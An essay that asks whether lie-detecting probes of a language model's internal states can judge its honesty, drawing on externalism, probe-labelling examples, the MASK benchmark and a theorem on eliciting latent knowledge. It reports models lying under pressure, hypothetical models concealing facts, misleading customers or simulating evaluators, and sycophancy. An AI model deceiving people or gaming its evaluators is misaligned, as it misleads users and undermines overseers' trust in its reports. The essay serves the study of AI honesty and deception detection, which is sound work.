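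## Whether a model's honesty can be read from its internal states alone

Externalism seems to rule out using a probe of a model's internal states to check its honesty. The probe would have to reliably track what the model believes, rather than what is true or what most of its training text supports. Researchers could then compare the probe's output with the model's statements and treat each mismatch as a possible lie.

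### The argument that it cannot

The argument has three premises:

1. A speaker who lies says something that she believes to be false.
2. What a model's statement means, and what the model believes, depend on the model's history as well as on its internal state.
3. A probe, or any other tool for looking inside a model, detects only the internal state.

The conclusion is that nobody can tell from the internal state alone whether a model is lying.

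Cappelen and Dever's case against looking inside AI systems leads to the same conclusion. Their loan applicant could not learn from SmartCredit's connections why the number 550 was about credit. If they are right, someone who suspects SmartCredit of misreporting its own assessment cannot learn from the connections what the number is about or what the state behind it is about. Researchers who study the insides of networks have not settled the matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists what fixes the content of a model's representations among the philosophical questions behind the field's open problems.

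### Adding the environment or settling for narrow content

Chalmers has to answer the argument because it threatens his own proposal. He wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would use the facts about an AI system's computation to produce a running list of the AI system's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, a judgement, with confidence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the goal of making that move. Such a log would expose many lies, since anyone could compare it with what the system told its users. But if externalism is correct, the facts about the computation don't fully determine what belongs in the log.

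One of his answers is to give the logging system facts about the environment too. He sees two difficulties with this. It isn't obvious in advance how to specify those facts, and sometimes nobody knows them. Nobody in 1750, for instance, knew what distinguishes Earth's water from Twin Earth's. Both difficulties arise for language models.

His other answer is to settle for narrow content, which depends on the internal state alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes one way to make this idea exact. Narrow content is a function that takes an environment and gives the wide content that the thought would have there. For the thought that someone would express as "Water is safe to drink", the function gives

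narrow content(Earth) = H₂O is safe to drink

narrow content(Twin Earth) = XYZ is safe to drink

The two models trained on matching text from before 1750 have the same function, so a researcher could know that function without knowing which planet a model came from. Not everyone accepts that such functions are a useful kind of content. The encyclopedia cites a thorough study in which Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne are pessimistic about the whole notion.

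For judging honesty, though, narrow content may work better than wide content. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. Suppose a woman has read that acetaminophen can damage the liver, doesn't know that it is paracetamol, and tells a friend that paracetamol cannot damage the liver. If content depends only on which drug the words refer to, she has denied what she believes, even though she isn't lying. The narrow contents of her statement and her belief don't conflict, because in some environments the two names would refer to different drugs. A model could be in her position if it had learned one name from British documents and the other from American ones without connecting them.

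### A conflict can survive reinterpretation

Catching a lie requires knowing that a statement and a belief conflict, which is often possible without knowing what either is about. Suppose an auditor finds two sets of books for the same company, one recording March sales of 500 and the other 900. She can't tell whether the figures are in dollars or pesos, but if both books use the same currency, the figures conflict.

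The text about Ann, Ben and Cleo had six readings on which the same sentences came out true. Suppose a model believes what it would express as "Ann taught Ben" but tells a user "Ann did not teach Ben". Each reading assigns different people to the names, but it does so for the belief and the statement alike, so the two contradict each other on all six. More generally, if s is a sentence and H is a training history,

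content("not s", H) = not content("s", H), for every H

This assumes only that "not" keeps its meaning, and "not" is one of the words whose meanings patterns in text fix best.

The same is true of the models from Earth and Twin Earth. Suppose each believes what it would express as "The water in this well is poisonous" and tells a traveller that the water is safe to drink. One model is lying about H₂O and the other about XYZ, but a researcher could catch either lie without knowing any chemistry.

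The two models trained on laymen's messages are also both honest, since both output "Arthritis can occur in the thigh" and, we can suppose, both believe it. If the community determines what "arthritis" means, one statement is false and the other is true. So a difference in history can change whether a statement is true without changing whether it is sincere.

This reply defeats the argument as stated, because the premises show only that someone who looks inside a model may not be able to tell what its lie is about. However, the reply works only if the same history fixes the content of both the statement and the belief in the same way, a condition like the auditor's assumption about the currency.

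### Slow switching

Philosophers have debated since the late 1980s whether people must meet a similar condition to know their own thoughts. If the content of Oscar's thoughts about water depends on chemistry he has never studied, it seems he would have to study chemistry to find out what he thinks.

Burge replied in 1988 with judgements such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". Anyone who makes this judgement thereby thinks that water is wet, so the judgement makes itself true. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004), a set of notes on his paper, quotes his view that a person knows the thought "simply by thinking it". The judgement contains the thought, so whatever the environment contributes to the thought it also contributes to the judgement, and "water" can't mean different things in the two.

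Paul Boghossian was not satisfied. His *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) argues that if outside relations determine what people think, people could not know their own minds. He used the case of slow switching, in which someone secretly moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. At first his word "water" still refers to H₂O, but after he has lived there long enough it refers to XYZ, and he never notices a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Boghossian's argument from memory in four steps, which come to this:

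1. If Oscar forgets nothing, then he still knows later whatever he knew earlier.
2. Oscar has forgotten nothing.
3. After the switch, Oscar doesn't know that he had the thought he used to express with "water".
4. So he didn't know it before the switch either.

The third step assumes that Oscar no longer has any thoughts about H₂O and so cannot recall his old one. An externalist can reject the first step, because a change in Oscar's surroundings might take away some of his knowledge without his forgetting anything.

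Boghossian's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Burge's judgements make themselves true only when they concern a thought the person is having at that moment. Judgements about past thoughts, or about lasting beliefs and desires, can be false. For example, someone can sincerely think "I believe that my brother is honest" without actually believing that he is.

This limit matters for language models because a model's lasting beliefs would be in its weights, while it makes each statement in a particular conversation. The beliefs and the statement may therefore get their content from different sources. The writers of the training text might determine what the model believes, while the people it is talking to determine what its statement means.

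The encyclopedia gives a real example of words that could cause this. British and American English swap the names "chicory" and "endive" for two salad greens. Suppose a model trained only on British text keeps a shop's stock list, believes what it would express as "We have chicory but no endive", and outputs that sentence to an American customer. If the customer's English determines what the statement means, the model has said the opposite of what it believes, although nothing in its activations conflicts. Most people would call this a misunderstanding, not a lie. So a researcher who found no conflict in the activations would be right to conclude that the model didn't lie, while one who compared the wide contents of its belief and statement would wrongly conclude that it did.

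How much Oscar's case threatens ordinary self-knowledge depends partly on how often switches happen. Many externalists reply that a driver can know she is looking at a barn without ruling out a fake barn front, and that people can know their thoughts without ruling out a secret move to another planet. But *Deference and Self-Knowledge* reports that other philosophers think switches are fairly common, especially on Burge's view of content. For language models, a mismatch between writers and users is normal, because much of the training text comes from other countries and decades. The mismatch makes no difference to most words, but it does matter for words like "chicory" and "computer".

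### When answers use a word in a new way

Post-training can create a mismatch between a single model's internal states and its use of a word. Suppose a company that sells ladders trains a model to answer customers' questions, and rewards it for calling a ladder "safe" whenever the ladder has passed an official load test. Pretraining gave the model states that track how likely a ladder is to hurt someone, and post-training doesn't change them. One ladder has passed the test but has a rung that tends to slip. The model tells a customer that this ladder is safe, even though the model's internal state marks it as dangerous.

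A probe for danger would find that the model's internal state conflicts with its answer. The model may be lying, or "safe" may now mean "has passed the load test" in its answers, in which case the answer is true and the model believes it. The activations are the same either way, so they can't show which is true. An auditor with two sets of books that disagree would face the same problem if she learned that one might be in dollars and the other in pesos.

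Further questions would help her counterpart. If the customer asks whether a rung could slip and the model answers yes, it is probably using "safe" in the narrower sense. If it answers no, a new meaning of "safe" no longer explains its answers. How the model would answer depends on its weights, so in a sense this evidence is internal too.

But the weights don't determine how customers may reasonably understand the word "safe". The answer is honest if the company displays its definition next to the chat window and misleading if it doesn't, in which case much of the blame belongs to the people who chose the reward. Reinterpretation needs some limit like this, because otherwise any consistent liar could claim to be telling the truth in a private language, as SmartCredit would if its users took "safe" to mean dangerous.

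### When no sentence matches the belief

The reply also assumes the model has a belief that the statement could match or contradict. Chalmers allows that an AI system might have attitudes to propositions that no sentence in its language or ours expresses, and that researchers might need new notation to write them down.

Suppose a model trained on hospital records sorts patients by a pattern in their blood tests. The pattern predicts who will get worse, but some patients who have it are infected and others are not. If a doctor asks the model whether a patient has an infection, neither "yes" nor "no" would report or contradict what the model believes about the patient. A probe trained on patients labeled "infected" or "not infected" would still output a number, as it would for any input.

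If the model confidently answers "yes", it is more like a student bluffing in an exam than a liar in the traditional sense, since it doesn't believe the answer is false. An honest answer would be that the tests suggest the patient will get worse but don't show why. A researcher who looked only for conflicts between the model's statements and its beliefs wouldn't distinguish the bluff from the honest answer.

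### Labels that carry modern meanings

Chalmers points out that researchers can find the right labels for a probe when the subject is a board game, but that this is much harder in realistic cases. If the model was trained on old text, even a researcher who knows all the relevant facts can attach the wrong label, because the sentence means something else in the model.

A model trained only on text up to 1913, when a computer was a person who did calculations, would sincerely answer that computers eat lunch. A researcher today would read "Computers eat lunch" and "Computers have mothers" as sentences about machines and label both false.

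To see what this does to a probe, suppose that only two features of the activations matter. The first, t, is 1 if the model treats a statement as true and −1 if the model treats it as false. The second, c, is 1 if the statement is about computers and 0 if it isn't. A linear probe that uses the total 2t − 4c fits all the researcher's labels:

| Statement | t | c | Total | Probe's output | Researcher's label |
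|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | True |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | False |
| Computers eat lunch | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | False |
| Computers have mothers | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | False |

The probe classifies every statement correctly by the researcher's labels. But when the model says that computers eat lunch, the probe outputs 0.12, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't believe what it is saying. This probe would make almost anything the model said about computers look like a lie.

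She might get a warning if her statements also included "Computers run on electricity", which she labels true and the model treats as false. The total would then have to decrease with t for statements about computers and increase with t for all others. No weighted sum of t and c can do both, so the probe would misclassify some statements, and she could look into why. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could learn the exception, and she would get no warning.

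The problem mostly disappears if she leaves statements about computers out of the probe's training data. A probe trained on undisputed statements, such as "Paris is in France", should give "Computers eat lunch" a high number, which matches the model's answer. She might still record the belief as false, but then she would be wrong about the model's truthfulness, not its honesty. Contrast-consistent search would also avoid the problem because it uses no labels, but she would still need an undisputed statement to tell which of its two groups contains the true statements.

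So the reply to the externalist argument holds in this case only if the probe's labels don't depend on the disputed words. A researcher who doesn't know that a word's meaning has changed won't know to leave it out.

### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Researchers can also measure honesty without looking inside the model. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 1,500 examples that compares what a model says under pressure to deceive with what it says without that pressure. It uses the traditional definition of lying and treats the model's unpressured answer as its belief, provided that the model answers related questions consistently.

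Each example is about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. The model also answers three neutral prompts about the same proposition and, for yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions that check whether its answers are consistent. Another language model then works out what each answer commits the model to. Ren and colleagues don't count it as a lie if the model avoids the question under pressure or gives inconsistent answers to the neutral prompts. On 150 examples they labelled by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

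Most of the 30 models tested lied often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. In the main comparison, no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models lie.

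The figures also don't show how often a model lies in everyday use. According to Scale Labs, which publishes MASK results, people wrote the pressure prompts adversarially against specific models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most categories, 15% to 25% of the prompts directly asked the model to contradict its belief, and about half did in the disinformation category. A model that writes a false press statement on request may well mislead readers, but it isn't deceiving the person who asked. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the situations and did not check separately whether the model had it.

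This method largely avoids the externalist argument because both answers come from the same model and use the same words, so any reinterpretation applies to both. The model from 1913 could say, both under pressure and in neutral conditions, that computers eat lunch. It would count as honest, although it would score lower on accuracy because the correct answers are modern ones. But if the pressure prompt tells a model to answer as the ladder company's sales assistant and the neutral prompt doesn't, the model may use "safe" differently in the two answers, and the test would count the difference as a lie.

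A bigger weakness is that the test can't detect dishonesty in a model that gives the same false answer with or without pressure. If a model had learned to conceal a fact from everyone, the test would count it as mistaken rather than dishonest. Looking inside the model might be the only way to detect the lie.

### What rewarding correct answers cannot guarantee

AI safety researchers call the task of getting such a model to report what it believes "eliciting latent knowledge". The facts are latent because they are hidden from the people asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the task mathematically and proves that one common approach to it can't guarantee success.

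In one of their examples, an AI system receives weather reports that contain only measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Call the thing asked about Y. The answer y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if the system considers no other value more probable, given what it has observed:

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations), for every possible value y′

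Here P is the system's own probability, which may be wrong, so an honest answer can be false.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system with enough information and ability is honest exactly when it is truthful. Developers might therefore train for honesty by rewarding true answers, but someone has to judge which answers are true. Suppose they train a system to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using the verdicts of an engineer who is always right about the code in the training set. The system could get full reward in training by reporting either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. The two methods give different answers only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

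The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform perfectly in training over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. Another theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes during training. If a system can learn to predict those mistakes, every system that performs optimally in all situations will simulate the evaluator.

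The main theorem doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome, so such training may still usually produce honest systems. The theorem also applies only to methods that evaluate a system by its behaviour. A method that used the internal states of the two code checkers might distinguish the honest one, and Friedl and colleagues suggest researching this. The theorem is therefore a reason to seek internal evidence, but a probe trained on the engineer's verdicts would have a similar problem, since those verdicts fit both "this code is correct" and "the engineer would approve this code".

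The theorems also avoid the difficulties that externalists raise, by assuming that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of those variables in a shared language. The hospital model violates the first assumption and the model from 1913 violates the second. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, asking what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in one's own model of the world. So their result shows that behaviour in training is not enough even when everyone agrees about what the words mean.

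### Deception without a single internal variable

Even if a model's internal state fixes everything it believes, as internalism holds, there may be no part of that state that a lie detector could measure. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* makes this argument about strategic deception, in which a system plans its actions to mislead someone. Saying that a system is deceiving someone describes it in terms of what it believes and wants. Researchers who study a network's internals describe how it computes, and nobody has a general method for translating between the two kinds of description.

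In the simplest case, one internal variable corresponds to one attitude. Some models have a direction in their activations that reliably makes them refuse a request, so a researcher can read off the decision to refuse. Other attitudes might consist of many simpler states, or a network might store the same fact in three slightly different ways and use one or another depending on the wording of the question. An attitude may also not be located in any particular part of a system. A chess program that searches through possible continuations knows, in a sense, that one move is better than another, but this knowledge consists in how the whole search works. Looking for the part that contains it would repeat the mistake of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford or Cambridge, who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the university is.

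The essay recommends studying the abilities that strategic deception requires, such as being able to model the world, oneself and the user, to pursue long-term goals, and to reason unobserved. Some of these may be easier to find inside a network than deception itself. But finding them would not show that a model was deceiving anyone, because a good teacher also tracks what her pupils believe and plans what to tell them.

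Detecting a simple lie may require less than detecting strategic deception. According to the essay, a model trained always to say the sky is green is not deceptive, because its answer doesn't depend on what it expects anyone to think. But if the model also has a state that marks the sky as blue and uses that state in other decisions, a probe could show that the model says something it doesn't believe. Beliefs like the chess program's may have no state for a probe to find, so researchers would have to infer them from many of the model's decisions.

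Researchers can also mistake the wrong internal variable for the right one. Chalmers discusses a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that occurs when the model is being sycophantic, meaning that it flatters the user. He points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the pattern may reflect the model's behaviour rather than anything the model represents. A pattern that seems to stand for deception needs the same scrutiny, since it might reflect the model's own behaviour, the topic of the conversation or a character in a story.

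### What to check in the training text

A researcher who wants to judge a model's honesty by probing its internal states has to make sure that the important words are used in the same way in the model's statement, in the belief behind it and in the labels she used to train the probe. Much of the evidence for this is in the training text. She doesn't have to settle what all the model's words refer to.

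She should find out when and where the text was written. She can then compare how it uses words with how the labelers' own writing uses them, which would probably draw attention to "computer". The comparison might not reveal that "chicory" and "endive" have swapped meanings, since both appear near "salad". She should therefore also check dictionaries from that period and country. When a probe indicates a lie, she can restate the sentence without the suspicious word. If the probe's output is low for "Computers eat lunch" but high for "People who calculate for a living eat lunch", the fault is probably in the labels, not the model.

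For post-training, she needs the example answers and the rule for rewarding answers. In the ladder case, these records would show that "safe" always followed the result of the load test, even when a ladder had a known fault. They might also show that the judges kept making the same kind of mistake. If so, the model may have learned to predict the judges, as one would expect from Friedl and colleagues' theorem about predictable mistakes.

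She should also check what the training text says about the claim. If most documents on the subject repeat the same error, or if someone has added thousands of invented documents that do, a model that repeats it may well be sincere. If nearly all the documents are right and the model uses the correct answer in its other decisions, ignorance is a poor explanation for a false statement.

Few outsiders can make these checks, because most developers don't publish their training text or post-training records. An outside auditor with the ladder company's weights, but none of its training records, could find that the model calls a ladder safe while an internal state marks it as dangerous. She might still be unable to tell whether the model was lying or using "safe" as the company had taught it to.
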